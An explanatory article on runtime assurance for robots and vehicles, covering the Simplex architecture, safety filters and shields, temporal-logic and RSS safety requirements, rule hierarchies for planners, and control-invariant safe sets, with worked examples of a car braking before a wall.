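# Runtime assurance and safety shields for robots

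## What runtime assurance is

Runtime assurance is a way of running a robot, vehicle or other machine on a controller that nobody has proved safe. While the machine operates, a second mechanism checks each action the controller proposes and replaces any that would lead to an accident with a safe one. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, list uses in cars, walking machines, manipulator arms, spacecraft and aircraft, including Auto GCAS, which pulls an F-16 fighter out of a dive before it hits the ground. Interest has grown with machine learning, because learned controllers often perform very well but are very hard to check in advance.

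### The control loop

A robot acts in a loop that usually repeats many times a second. Software uses sensor measurements to estimate the state, a list of numbers describing everything about the robot and its surroundings that matters for what happens next. A planner or a policy then picks an action. A planner uses a model of the world to search through possible sequences of actions. A policy is a function from states to actions, now often a neural network. Motors and brakes carry out the action, and the state changes according to the dynamics, the physical laws that determine the next state from the current state and the action.

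Suppose a car is 10 m from a wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s, and the control loop runs ten times a second. The car's state is its distance from the wall and its speed, and its action is an acceleration between −1 and 1 m/s². If the controller picks full acceleration, then one pass later the car is 9.595 m from the wall and moving at 4.1 m/s. With full braking, it would be at 9.605 m and 3.9 m/s. The two positions differ by only 1 cm, so no single pass looks dangerous. But the car needs 8 m to stop from 4 m/s, which leaves a margin of 2 m, and about a quarter of a second of full acceleration uses that up. After that, the car is still 9 m from the wall but will hit it whatever the controller does.

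Many policies now come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error over many attempts, or episodes. The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a), a number that scores each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the car, the reward might subtract one point for every second until it has parked near the wall and 100 points for a collision. Some learners build a model of the dynamics as they go. Others are "model-free" and learn only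 which actions have tended to lead to high returns, so even the finished policy includes no model of how the car moves.

### Why checking a controller beforehand is hard

Verification means establishing that a system meets its requirements. An engineer can verify a simple braking rule on paper from the equations of motion, but neural networks are harder to verify. In *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) point out that data-driven controllers are at least partly black boxes, which makes it hard to derive a rigorous proof about them. Researchers have proved some networks safe, but Hobbs and colleagues observe that the complexity of these systems often rules out such a proof.

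That leaves testing, but showing that failures are rare enough would take a great deal of it. Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" only if it happens at most about once in a billion flight hours. For automated driving, Hess and colleagues cite estimates that hundreds of millions of test miles would be needed. No one can list every situation that can arise on a road, and the rare ones, which tend to be the dangerous ones, hardly appear in test drives or training data. Conditions also change after deployment, so the original data may become inadequate.

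Some failures have little to do with what the network has learned. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) mention attackers who place specially designed patches in a scene to make a network misread it, as well as problems with timing. The hardware that speeds up neural networks is designed for a good average response time, but its worst-case timing can be erratic. A car moving at 4 m/s travels another 40 cm for every tenth of a second that a braking command is late.

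### A second controller in the loop

Runtime assurance leaves the complicated controller unverified and adds a few simpler parts around it. The complicated controller, called the primary controller, carries out the task and may be a learned policy, a planner or a person. A backup controller is simple enough to trust and can keep the robot safe starting from any state in a known set. At each step, a monitor determines whether the primary controller's proposed action is allowed. Decision logic then sends either that action or the backup's to the motors, and controls when the primary controller takes over again. In the car, the backup is full braking, and the monitor allows the primary controller to accelerate only if braking afterwards would still stop the car short of the wall.

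Hobbs and colleagues describe runtime assurance as a function that takes the current state x and the desired input u_des and returns the actual input u_act. Its first purpose is to keep the system safe. Subject to that, it keeps u_act as close to u_des as possible. Most of the time the two inputs are identical.

This function does not depend on how the primary controller works inside. The safety proof therefore gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when they retrain or replace the network. This is the main attraction for anyone who wants to update a robot's software every few weeks. The guarantee still depends on other assumptions, such as an accurate model of the car and working sensors.

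Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance adds expense, components that can fail and openings for an attacker. They advise against it where a simple controller would meet the requirements, or where engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively. They also think engineers who use it still need some confidence in the primary controller.

The two-layered design is now used around learned components, and *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) describes it as common in modern systems. Nesti and colleagues built it for an inverted pendulum and for a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. They ran the neural network under Linux and the monitor and backup under a separate operating system on the same chip, with a thin layer of software keeping the two apart. A crash or break-in on the Linux side should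 therefore not affect the backup.

### From factory upgrades to flight control

Runtime assurance predates the present wave of machine learning. It grew out of a problem in the 1990s, when factories and armed forces were keeping outdated computers because replacing software in a running plant was too risky. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had developed a better process and demonstrated it in a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to change them had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

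Dependable systems of the time ran copies of a program on several computers and used the output that the majority agreed on. This protects against a broken computer, but not against design errors, because every copy shares them. It also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the "upgrade paradox". If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old majority outvotes the upgraded ones, but if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version brings down the system.

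Their answer was the Simplex architecture, which rests on what they call analytic redundancy. Two programs are analytically redundant if both satisfy a given set of requirements, even though their outputs differ. Similarly, an airliner's oxygen masks are worse than its pressurised cabin in most ways, but both keep the passengers alive. An old, well-understood controller can likewise take over from a new one that misbehaves. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the method to a chemical vapour deposition system, which is standard equipment in semiconductor manufacturing.

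Lui Sha, by then at the University of Illinois, later made the general case. Sha (2001) used a small model of reliability to question a view many engineers held, that diversity makes software robust, for instance that three teams should write a program independently and take a majority vote of the results. Foo's seminar slides on the article, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, set out the model. The probability that a program runs for a time t without failing is R = e^(−kCt/E), where C is its logical complexity (roughly, the number of cases a tester has to check), E is the effort spent on developing it, and k is a constant. If three teams split a fixed budget, each gets E/3, which cubes the reliability of each version. Instead of one program with a reliability of 0.9, the budget produces three with 0.73 each. The chance that at least two of the three work is about 0.82,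 which is worse than the single program.

The result reverses at higher reliabilities. In the same formula, voting does better once the single program's reliability would exceed about 0.96, a level that safety-critical software should reach anyway. But the calculation assumes that the three teams make independent mistakes, and Foo notes that no method exists to ensure this. The more useful lesson is that halving a program's complexity, C, improves its reliability as much as doubling the effort, which is a reason to have one small component that covers only the critical functions. A lecture at the University of Illinois gives power steering as an everyday example. The driver must never lose the ability to steer, so a mechanical link remains when the power fails, and only the ease of steering depends on the complicated part.

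Sha's favourite illustration is sorting a list. Bubble sort is slow, but simple enough to verify. Suppose a faster program exists that nobody has managed to verify. In Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the fast program can rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or alter any. When it finishes, a quick pass down the list checks that the items are in order. If they are not, or if a timer runs out first, bubble sort sorts the list. The output is therefore always correct, no matter what did the fast sorting, and bubble sort guarantees a minimum speed.

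A robot's commands are harder to check than a list, because often nobody can tell whether a steering command is the correct one. Sha instead checks the state that the command would lead to. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the command is allowed, even if it is a bad one. The same reasoning applies to people. A patient may press a button for more morphine after surgery, and because no one can verify what a patient will do, the infusion pump has to be safe whatever the patient presses.

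Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight-control programs. The normal one was new and sophisticated, while the secondary one used control laws from the older Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. Sha argues that the normal program should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable.

The Boeing 777 is good evidence that aircraft makers keep a simpler control program in reserve, but weak evidence that they check individual actions. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a handbook chapter by a Boeing engineer, describes three modes: Normal, Secondary and Direct. The flight computers drop from Normal to Secondary when equipment failures leave them unable to support Normal, for instance after a total loss of airspeed and altitude data. This is a fallback after a fault, whereas a monitor would examine each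 command and reject the dangerous ones. Secondary mode even lacks some protective functions, such as the one that resists too steep a bank. In Normal mode that function only makes the control wheel heavier, and a pilot who pushes hard enough can override it.

### Verification, penalties and emergency stops

Runtime assurance still requires verifying the monitor and the backup before deployment, which can be hard. The advantage is that both are usually far smaller than the primary controller. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, complain that much of the Simplex literature assumes a verified backup and a correct switch, which they call very strong assumptions.

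A penalty in the reward only influences what a policy learns, whereas runtime assurance blocks unsafe actions during operation, regardless of their expected reward. Suppose a risky approach to the wall earns one point more than a cautious one, and a collision loses 100. A policy that maximises expected return will choose the risky approach whenever it raises the chance of a collision by less than one percentage point. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but never to zero, and may also keep the car from approaching the wall at all. Hobbs and colleagues likewise argue that, for penalties in general, the right weight is difficult to find and no weight guarantees safety in operation.

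An emergency stop acts on the running machine, but in its simplest form it waits for a person to press a button or for a sensor to trip. If the sensor trips 5 m from a wall and the car needs 8 m to stop, the car will hit the wall. Stopping is also not always safe. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup controller may have to fly it in a circle through clear air instead. The distinction is not sharp, though, because an automatic brake that accounts for speed and acts while there is still room to stop is a simple case of runtime assurance. Hobbs and colleagues list emergency braking among the names for runtime assurance.

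### Names in different fields

The idea has many names because people in several fields invented it separately. Control engineers, including Hess and colleagues, mostly call it a safety filter. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines, usually call it a "shield", and some reinforcement learning researchers use that word for any mechanism that blocks unsafe actions during training. The primary controller is also called the "advanced", "nominal" or "complex" controller, and the backup is also called the "baseline", "recovery" or "safety" controller. Hobbs and colleagues reserve "reversionary" for a backup that finishes the mission itself instead of handing control back as soon as the danger has passed.

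Here, "runtime assurance" means the combination of monitor, backup and decision logic around a primary controller. A "safety filter" is any mechanism that takes a state and a proposed action and returns an action meant to be safe, whether or not it contains a separate backup. A "shield" is a safety filter computed automatically from a logical specification and a finite model of the environment.

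## Safety requirements written in a form a planner can use

A monitor can check an action only against a requirement that a computer can evaluate. For example, "keep away from people" must be written as a formula over quantities the robot measures or predicts. Engineers can write these formulas in several languages, which differ in what they can express and how well a planner can use them.

### Inequalities on the state

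The simplest kind of requirement is an inequality that the state must satisfy at every moment. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft flying in formation at the same altitude, which must never come within 30 m of each other. If the leader is at (x_L, y_L) and the wingman at (x_W, y_W), the requirement is

φ(x) = √((x_L − x_W)² + (y_L − y_W)²) − 30 ≥ 0.

φ is 20 at a distance of 50 m and −5 at 25 m. The states that satisfy all such inequalities form the constraint set. All other states form the failure set, which the robot must never enter. For the car approaching the wall, the constraint set contains every state in which the distance to the wall is at least zero.

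A robot in the constraint set may still be unable to avoid failure, like the car that is 9 m from the wall but moving too fast to stop in time. The safe set contains only the states from which the car can avoid the failure set forever. It is smaller than the constraint set and depends on the brakes as well as on the requirement.

An inequality on the physical state also applies only to the current moment, so it can forbid an open valve but not a valve that is closed too soon after opening.

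### Requirements over time

Temporal logic adds the missing notion of time. The most common version, linear temporal logic (LTL), starts from statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the valve is open". *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) builds formulas from these statements with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators. X p means that p holds at the next step. p U q means that q holds at some point and that p holds until then. F p, "eventually p", is short for "true U p", and G p, "always p", is short for ¬F¬p. Engineers can nest these operators. For example, GF kitchen requires a robot to keep returning to the kitchen forever, and G(request ⇒ F response) requires a response to every request.

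Monitors mostly use the safety fragment of LTL. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a safety specification as one where every violating run has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. "The tank never holds less than 1 litre" is a safety specification, because a single reading below 1 litre proves a violation. "The robot eventually reaches the charger" is not, because the robot might always get there later, so a monitor could never report a violation. Adding a ten-second deadline makes it a safety specification, because the monitor can check after ten seconds whether the robot has reached the charger.

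Alshiekh and colleagues also mention a valve that, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. With one reading per second, the formula is

G((¬open ∧ X open) ⇒ (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

Software can translate any LTL safety formula into a safety automaton. This consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule for moving to the next state on each new reading, and a subset of states that count as safe. A run satisfies the formula exactly when it visits only safe states. For the valve, five states are enough:

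| Current state | If the next reading is "open" | If the next reading is "closed" |
|---|---|---|
| Closed (start) | Open for 1 s | Closed |
| Open for 1 s | Open for 2 s | Violated |
| Open for 2 s | Open for 3 s or more | Violated |
| Open for 3 s or more | Open for 3 s or more | Closed |
| Violated | Violated | Violated |

The automaton provides the memory that the inequality lacked. If engineers add its state to the physical state, the requirement becomes "never enter Violated", and Violated is an ordinary failure set. Methods for inequalities then also work for temporal requirements, though on a larger set of states. Tumova and colleagues note that, for LTL in general, the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula but is usually much smaller in practice.

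On its own, the automaton only detects violations. Abate, Feron and Coogan, in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that by the time a monitor recognises an approaching violation, a physical system may be unable to avoid it. Unlike the valve, which can stay open at will, a car needs time to stop.

### Scoring how well a run satisfies a requirement

An LTL formula is either satisfied or not, which does little to help a planner choose between two acceptable paths. Signal temporal logic (STL) works on continuous quantities and puts explicit time limits on the operators. Its basic statements have the form μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ might be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a required minimum. *STL-GCS* (2026) presents a planner that takes STL formulas as input. It gives the example G_[0,T] safe ∧ F_[0,10] goal, which requires the robot to stay clear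 of obstacles throughout period T and reach the goal within ten seconds.

Each formula has a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. The score of a basic statement is the value of μ. "Always" takes the minimum over time, "eventually" takes the maximum, "and" takes the smaller of the two scores, and "not" reverses the sign.

If the rule is "always at least 0.5 m away" and a robot measures distances of 2.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.1 m, subtracting 0.5 gives 1.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6 m. The score is the minimum, 0.3 m, which means the robot could have passed up to 0.3 m closer without breaking the rule. This margin is also large enough to rule out a violation between measurements. If the robot measures ten times a second and the distance changes by at most 4 m/s, the distance can dip at most 0.2 m below the lower of two consecutive readings,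 so the robot never came closer than 0.6 m.

But the minimum discards a lot of information. A robot that comes within 0.8 m once gets the same score as one that stays at 0.8 m for an hour. Minima and maxima also have kinks, which make the score hard to optimise. According to Tumova and colleagues, planners either introduce yes-or-no variables, whose number grows with the length of the plan, or replace the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations, which may produce a plan that is only locally optimal.

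### A traffic rule made explicit

Some requirements already exist as law, but in words such as "reasonable care". Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turned part of this into formulas. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), starts from five common-sense rules, one of which is not to hit someone from behind. For two cars travelling in the same direction, it requires the rear car to keep a minimum distance of

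d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)}.

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as b_max while the rear car accelerates at up to a during its response time and then brakes at b_min or more. The first three terms are the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's.

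For the car in the running example, with a response time of 0.1 s, the first three terms give a required distance to a stationary car of 0.4 + 0.005 + 8.405 = 8.81 m. If the car in front is also moving at 4 m/s and brakes at no more than 2 m/s², it travels at least another 4 m before it stops, so 4.81 m is enough.

When the distance falls below d_min, the rear car must respond properly, which means braking at b_min or more after the response time until the distance is safe again. If it has already stopped, it must not start moving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the car in front never brakes harder than b_max or drives backwards. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, describes such a rule as a safety condition paired with a proper response, which correspond closely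 to a monitor's test and a backup controller. The proper response can involve hard braking that a comfortable driver would have avoided.

The guarantee depends on the parameters. If the front car in the example brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 2, it stops within 2 m, and a rear car 4.81 m behind may hit it. If engineers set b_max to infinity, the rear car would have to treat every moving car as stationary, and traffic would barely flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should choose the values, because these values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

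### Formulas that hold while the harm happens

A proof that a robot satisfies a formula is useful only to the extent that the formula expresses the right requirement. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification from validation, which checks that a system meets its users' needs. Runtime assurance helps with verification but not with validation.

A misplaced symbol can make a formula permit the behavior it was meant to forbid. Tumova and colleagues give a formula for an office robot that should, among other things, avoid an epoxy floor, and they write that part as ¬G epoxy. This means "not always on the epoxy", so a robot that drives across the floor and off again satisfies it. The correct version is G ¬epoxy, which means "always off the epoxy". A monitor built from the printed formula would not raise an alarm while the robot crossed the floor.

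Other formulas are written correctly but omit a requirement. A robot that never opens the valve satisfies the three-second rule, but if the valve exists to relieve pressure, the tank may burst without any violation. The 0.5 m rule omits speed, so a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² and passes a person at 0.8 m and 4 m/s still satisfies it with a score of 0.3 m, although the robot would need 8 m to stop if the person stumbled into its path. A better rule would require a distance of at least 0.5 m plus the stopping distance, which is v²/2 for this robot. At 0.8 m, the robot could then move at no more than about 0.8 m/s.

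RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, but a car that satisfies every rule can still be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose this aim because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot rule out a crash whatever it does, and a rule against ever being in that position would stop it from driving at all.

### Three ways to carry a requirement

Suppose a delivery robot must stay 0.5 m away from people and can take either a short corridor or a long one. Someone is standing in the short corridor, which is too narrow for the robot to pass them at that distance. The following designs all share the same formula, but the robot's behaviour depends on which component uses it.

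If only a filter has the formula, the planner sends the robot into the short corridor because that is the quickest route in its model. The filter stops the robot in front of the person. The planner has no information about the rule, so it proposes driving forward again, and the filter stops the robot again. The robot is safe but may stay stuck there indefinitely. At most, a learning planner could learn over time that some actions never take effect.

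A shield can instead act before the planner and give it a list of allowed actions at each step. Alshiekh and colleagues describe both arrangements. With a list, the planner chooses only among allowed actions, so it may turn the robot round when "forward" disappears from the list in front of the person. But the robot still enters the corridor, because every step up to that point was allowed. The list covers only the current step, so the planner can't take later restrictions into account unless it can also request the list for states it expects to reach.

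The third design gives the formula to the planner as a constraint. The planner evaluates the rule on paths the robot has not yet taken, finds that every path through the short corridor breaks it, and takes the long corridor from the start. This search over possible futures is what "reasoning about its own constraints" means for a planner. The search doesn't require understanding why robots shouldn't drive into people, so a planner given the epoxy formula would apply that wrong constraint just as correctly.

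Abate and colleagues propose an assurance mechanism that falls between a filter and full planning. It can request the primary controller's next several control laws and simulate the result under all possible disturbances. If the sequence provably returns the robot to the region where the backup controller works, the robot may temporarily leave that region. A controller that can provide a plan therefore has more freedom than one that proposes a single action. The robot also stores the verified plan so that it can follow it back to the region if the next request fails.

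A robot that plans with a constraint still needs a filter, because the planner is a large, unverified program whose search may fail or run out of time. With a good planner, though, the filter should rarely have to act.

### Why a cost is weaker than a constraint

Many planners have no hard constraints, only an objective that includes a penalty for breaking rules. As with penalties in reinforcement learning, the planner can then break a rule if doing so improves the rest of the objective enough. Sometimes, too, no fixed penalty coefficient yields the best solution that satisfies the constraint. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints over penalties in deep learning, proves this for a small example.

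In an invented example, a robot may spend at most 2 s of a trip close to people. Route A takes 10 s, with 6 s close to people. Route B takes 18 s, with 2 s close to people, and route C takes 20 s and avoids people entirely. B is the fastest route that meets the limit. If the planner instead minimizes travel time plus a penalty of c for each second close to people, the totals are 10 + 6c, 18 + 2c and 20. B beats A only if c is above 2, and it beats C only if c is below 1, so no value of c selects B. The planner picks A, which breaks the limit, when c is below about 1.67, and C, which is slower than necessary, when c is above that.

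Penalizing only the time beyond the 2 s limit would fix this example, since any penalty above 2 points per second would make the planner choose B. But the planner would still be trading violations of the limit against travel time, whereas a planner with a constraint discards A before comparing travel times.

### Planning over a moving horizon

A robot cannot plan its whole future in detail, so most planners compute a plan for a limited time ahead, called the horizon. The robot carries out the first part of the plan, and the planner then computes a new one from the robot's new state. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning.

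A short horizon can make a constraint useless. Suppose the car's planner plans one second ahead and requires only that the car not hit the wall within that second. Full acceleration meets this requirement, because after one second the car is 5.5 m from the wall, but it is then moving at 5 m/s and needs 12.5 m to stop. Each plan must therefore end in a state from which the car can keep satisfying the requirement.

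Temporal logic makes this harder, because a mission may have no end. *Attraction-Based Receding Horizon Path Planning with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2012) gives the example of visiting place A between any two visits to B, and vice versa. A planner can handle such missions by combining a map of the robot's possible moves with the automaton for the formula. Each node in the combined graph records the robot's location and its progress in the mission. Tumova and colleagues explain that if the map is finite and deterministic, a solution exists exactly when the graph contains a path into a loop that passes through an accepting state, which the automaton must visit again and again. The robot can then carry out the mission by following the path once and repeating the loop forever.

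The planner can then optimise for another goal within each horizon, such as collecting rewards, as long as it can still reach such a loop. It must also make progress towards the loop, or it could postpone the mission in every new plan. *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Control for Finite Deterministic Systems* (2012) presents a method that does this and guarantees that the infinite run satisfies the formula. The guarantee applies to a finite, deterministic model, in which each move always takes the robot to the expected place.

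### Rules that cannot all be kept

Suppose a car must not hit other vehicles and must stay off the shoulder, but the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly and the car can avoid it only by swerving onto the shoulder. If both rules are hard constraints, no plan satisfies them, so the planner returns nothing in an emergency. A list of allowed actions would be empty for the same reason. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes work that puts German traffic rules into temporal logic, but notes that real driving often involves rules that a car cannot satisfy together.

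Engineers can rank the rules instead. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) rank trajectories by the most important rules each one satisfies. With three rules there are eight ranks, and a trajectory that satisfies only the top rule comes fourth, just ahead of one that satisfies only the other two. In their shoulder example, the car swerves when "no collision" is the top rule.

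One planner converts the ranking of rules into a single reward, which avoids a separate optimisation for every combination of rules. A satisfied rule earns a^(N−i+1) points, where N is the number of rules, i is the rule's position in the ranking and a is slightly above 2. With a = 2.01 and three rules, the points are 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01, so the top rule is worth more than the other two together. Average robustness breaks ties. The planner first scores 7,776 rough trajectories in under 0.04 s, then refines the best one, and produces about seven to ten plans per second in simulation. It assumes that the future paths of other vehicles are known, and the refinement may stop at a plan that is only locally optimal.

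When a planner must break a rule, the size of the violation also matters. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) defines a rule as a function that measures the degree of violation. If a car must exceed a 45 km/h speed limit, a yes-or-no rule counts 50 km/h and 90 km/h as equal violations. Multiplying the excess speed by the time above the limit makes 90 km/h the larger violation for the same length of time. Minimum-violation planning chooses the trajectory with the smallest violations, in order of priority.

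Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, work through the case of a car behind a broken-down vehicle. The car cannot both stay in its lane and make progress. They grade each violation in whole numbers, with zero for none, and rank avoiding a collision above making progress, and progress above staying in lane:

| Trajectory | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane |
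|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Overtakes, does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gets furthest, does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Stays in lane, makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The planner compares the columns from left to right, and a later column matters only when the earlier ones are equal. The first trajectory wins. Standard robustness would have tied the top two trajectories, because both go equally far over the line and the score ignores how long they stay there. Halder and colleagues use a score that combines distance and duration. They also chose coarse grades deliberately, because with exact numbers the planner would prefer a violation of 3.005 to one of 3.006 on a higher-ranked rule, even if that raised the violation of a lower-ranked rule from 2 to 100. When two trajectories' violations fall in the same band, the grades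 can reverse the order that exact numbers would give.

Because a minimum-violation plan breaks a rule on purpose, Halder and colleagues want a safety operator or a verification system to approve it before the car follows it. If the plan is not approved, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

Ranking rules makes a planner's choice predictable, but someone has to choose the ranking. Censi and colleagues allow it to be incomplete, so an international set of rules can leave some pairs unordered for each country to settle. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as a pair that may have no order. The order may also depend on the situation. In *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, progress may rank above keeping to the correct side of the road for an ambulance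 on duty.

Some rankings are hard to defend in every case. Censi and colleagues describe a car that will hit an obstacle in its own lane unless it swerves into an oncoming vehicle. They rank collisions that are the car's fault as worse than other collisions, so the car stays in its lane. This seems reasonable here, but under a strict ranking the slightest at-fault collision is worse than the most severe one caused by someone else. Placing a rule about injuries above both would avoid that, but it would make an otherwise blameless car responsible for a crash that it could have let someone else cause.

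### Requirements that change during operation

A robot exploring an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it moves, and each one adds a safety requirement. Computing a new shield from scratch takes time, and the robot keeps moving meanwhile. Preparing a shield in advance for every arrangement of obstacles is infeasible, because a grid of 20 by 20 cells, each blocked or free, has 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements.

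In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) prepare a small shield for each of 400 cells. Each shield lists the actions that keep the robot out of its cell forever. When the robot detects obstacles, the software keeps only the actions that every blocked cell's shield allows.

The intersection of the small shields can leave the robot with no allowed action, for example when one obstacle leaves only a left turn open and another only a right turn. The software removes these dead ends, then any state from which the robot cannot avoid one, and repeats this until nothing changes. This is faster than starting from scratch because the small shields have already ruled out most unsafe moves.

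Corsi and colleagues consider a robot that sees only a small square around itself, so an obstacle may lie just outside its view. They surround the square with an imaginary fence that the robot must never touch, so that every allowed action leaves it a way to stay inside the known area. Sometimes a new shield that accounts for a newly visible obstacle has no safe action at the robot's current position. The robot then keeps using the old shield until a new one covers its position. The old shield remains valid as long as the obstacles do not move.

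They tested the method in simulation on 70 random navigation problems with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Preparation took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest. During operation, adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than recomputing it. There were no collisions, as the proof implies. But the robot model has a time step of 0.1 s, so a real robot would often have to wait for the shield to adapt. The robot also sometimes got stuck. The proof does not cover moving obstacles such as people.

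### Commands that are safe but ruin the mission

A car can avoid every collision and still fail at its task, by missing a required stop or running out of fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends the monitor to cover such failures. The paper defines a mission by its required checkpoints, goal region, restricted regions and remaining fuel. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor simulates the command for several steps and checks at each step whether the car keeps a safe distance from other vehicles and the road edge, and whether it can still complete the mission. If either check fails, the car slows down and follows its lane instead.

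They tested it in a driving simulator with deliberately faulty commands that skipped checkpoints, entered restricted regions or wasted fuel. Each method went through 108 runs:

| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-region violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No runtime assurance | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Prediction, driving safety only | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
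| Mission check on the current state | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Mission check with prediction | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.15 |

The zeros are weak evidence about the quality of the driving-safety monitors, which had no information about checkpoints or fuel. The comparison between the two mission checks is more informative. Detecting faults from the current state did not improve the completion rate, because by then the mission could often no longer be completed. Looking further ahead raised the rate from 0.52 with a horizon of one step to 0.72 with four and 0.73 with eight. In a smaller trial of 36 runs per method, with a learned policy issuing the commands, the mission monitor raised completion from 0.28 to 0.75.

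The framework is a good design for detecting hopeless commands early, but it does not prove that the car stays safe. Its simulation stops at the horizon, like the one-second plan towards the wall, so an accepted command may leave the car with no way out afterwards. The fallback is also unverified. Tsai and Hariri examined 30 failed missions and found that the fallback was activated in all of them and that 24 involved a failure of driving safety.

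## Which states are safe

A robot can be following every rule and still be unable to avoid breaking one, like the car that is 9 m from the wall but moving too fast to stop. Whether a state is safe depends on everything that could happen afterwards, and a monitor with a tenth of a second per decision cannot check every possible future. Control theorists avoid this search by looking for a set of states that the robot can always stay within.

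### Invariant sets

A set of states is forward invariant under a given controller if every run that starts in the set stays in it forever. If the set also contains no failure states, every run that starts in it is safe.

If the controller has not been chosen, a set is control invariant when some controller could keep the robot in it. That is, for every state x in the set Ω, some permitted action u leads to a next state f(x, u) that is also in Ω, where f is the dynamics. A safe set is a control-invariant set that lies inside the constraint set.

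The union of two safe sets is also safe, because the robot can stay within whichever set it started in. A single largest safe set therefore exists, called the viability kernel. A robot that starts outside it will eventually fail whatever it does.

For robots that move continuously, only the boundary of a closed set needs checking, because a state can't leave the set without crossing it. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use a theorem by Nagumo, under which a closed set is control invariant exactly when, at every point on its boundary, some permitted action moves the state inwards or along the boundary.

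### The car's safe set

Let the car be at distance d from the wall, moving towards it at speed v, with brakes that can slow it by up to a. It needs v²/(2a) to stop, so it is safe when that is at most d, or equivalently when

h(d, v) = 2ad − v² ≥ 0.

At a distance of 10 m and a speed of 4 m/s, with a = 1 m/s², h = 20 − 16 = 4. The car's margin is h/(2a) = 2 m.

To confirm that these states form a safe set, consider how h changes. If the car accelerates at u, its distance changes at the rate −v and its speed at the rate u, so

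dh/dt = −2av − 2vu = −2v(a + u).

Full braking (u = −a) makes the derivative of h zero, so h stays at 4 until the car stops 2 m from the wall. If the state is on the boundary, where h = 0, full braking keeps it there, as Nagumo's theorem requires.

No larger set would be safe. Since u can't go below −a, h never rises while the car is moving towards the wall. A car that has stopped short of the wall has h = 2ad, which is at least zero, so a car with a negative h can never stop short of it.

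The same formula gives the cost of other actions. At 4 m/s, coasting uses up the car's margin in half a second, about twice as long as full acceleration takes. In a control loop that runs ten times a second, full acceleration has this effect:

| Passes at full acceleration | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.000 | 4.0 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 9.595 | 4.1 | 2.38 |
| 2 | 9.180 | 4.2 | 0.72 |
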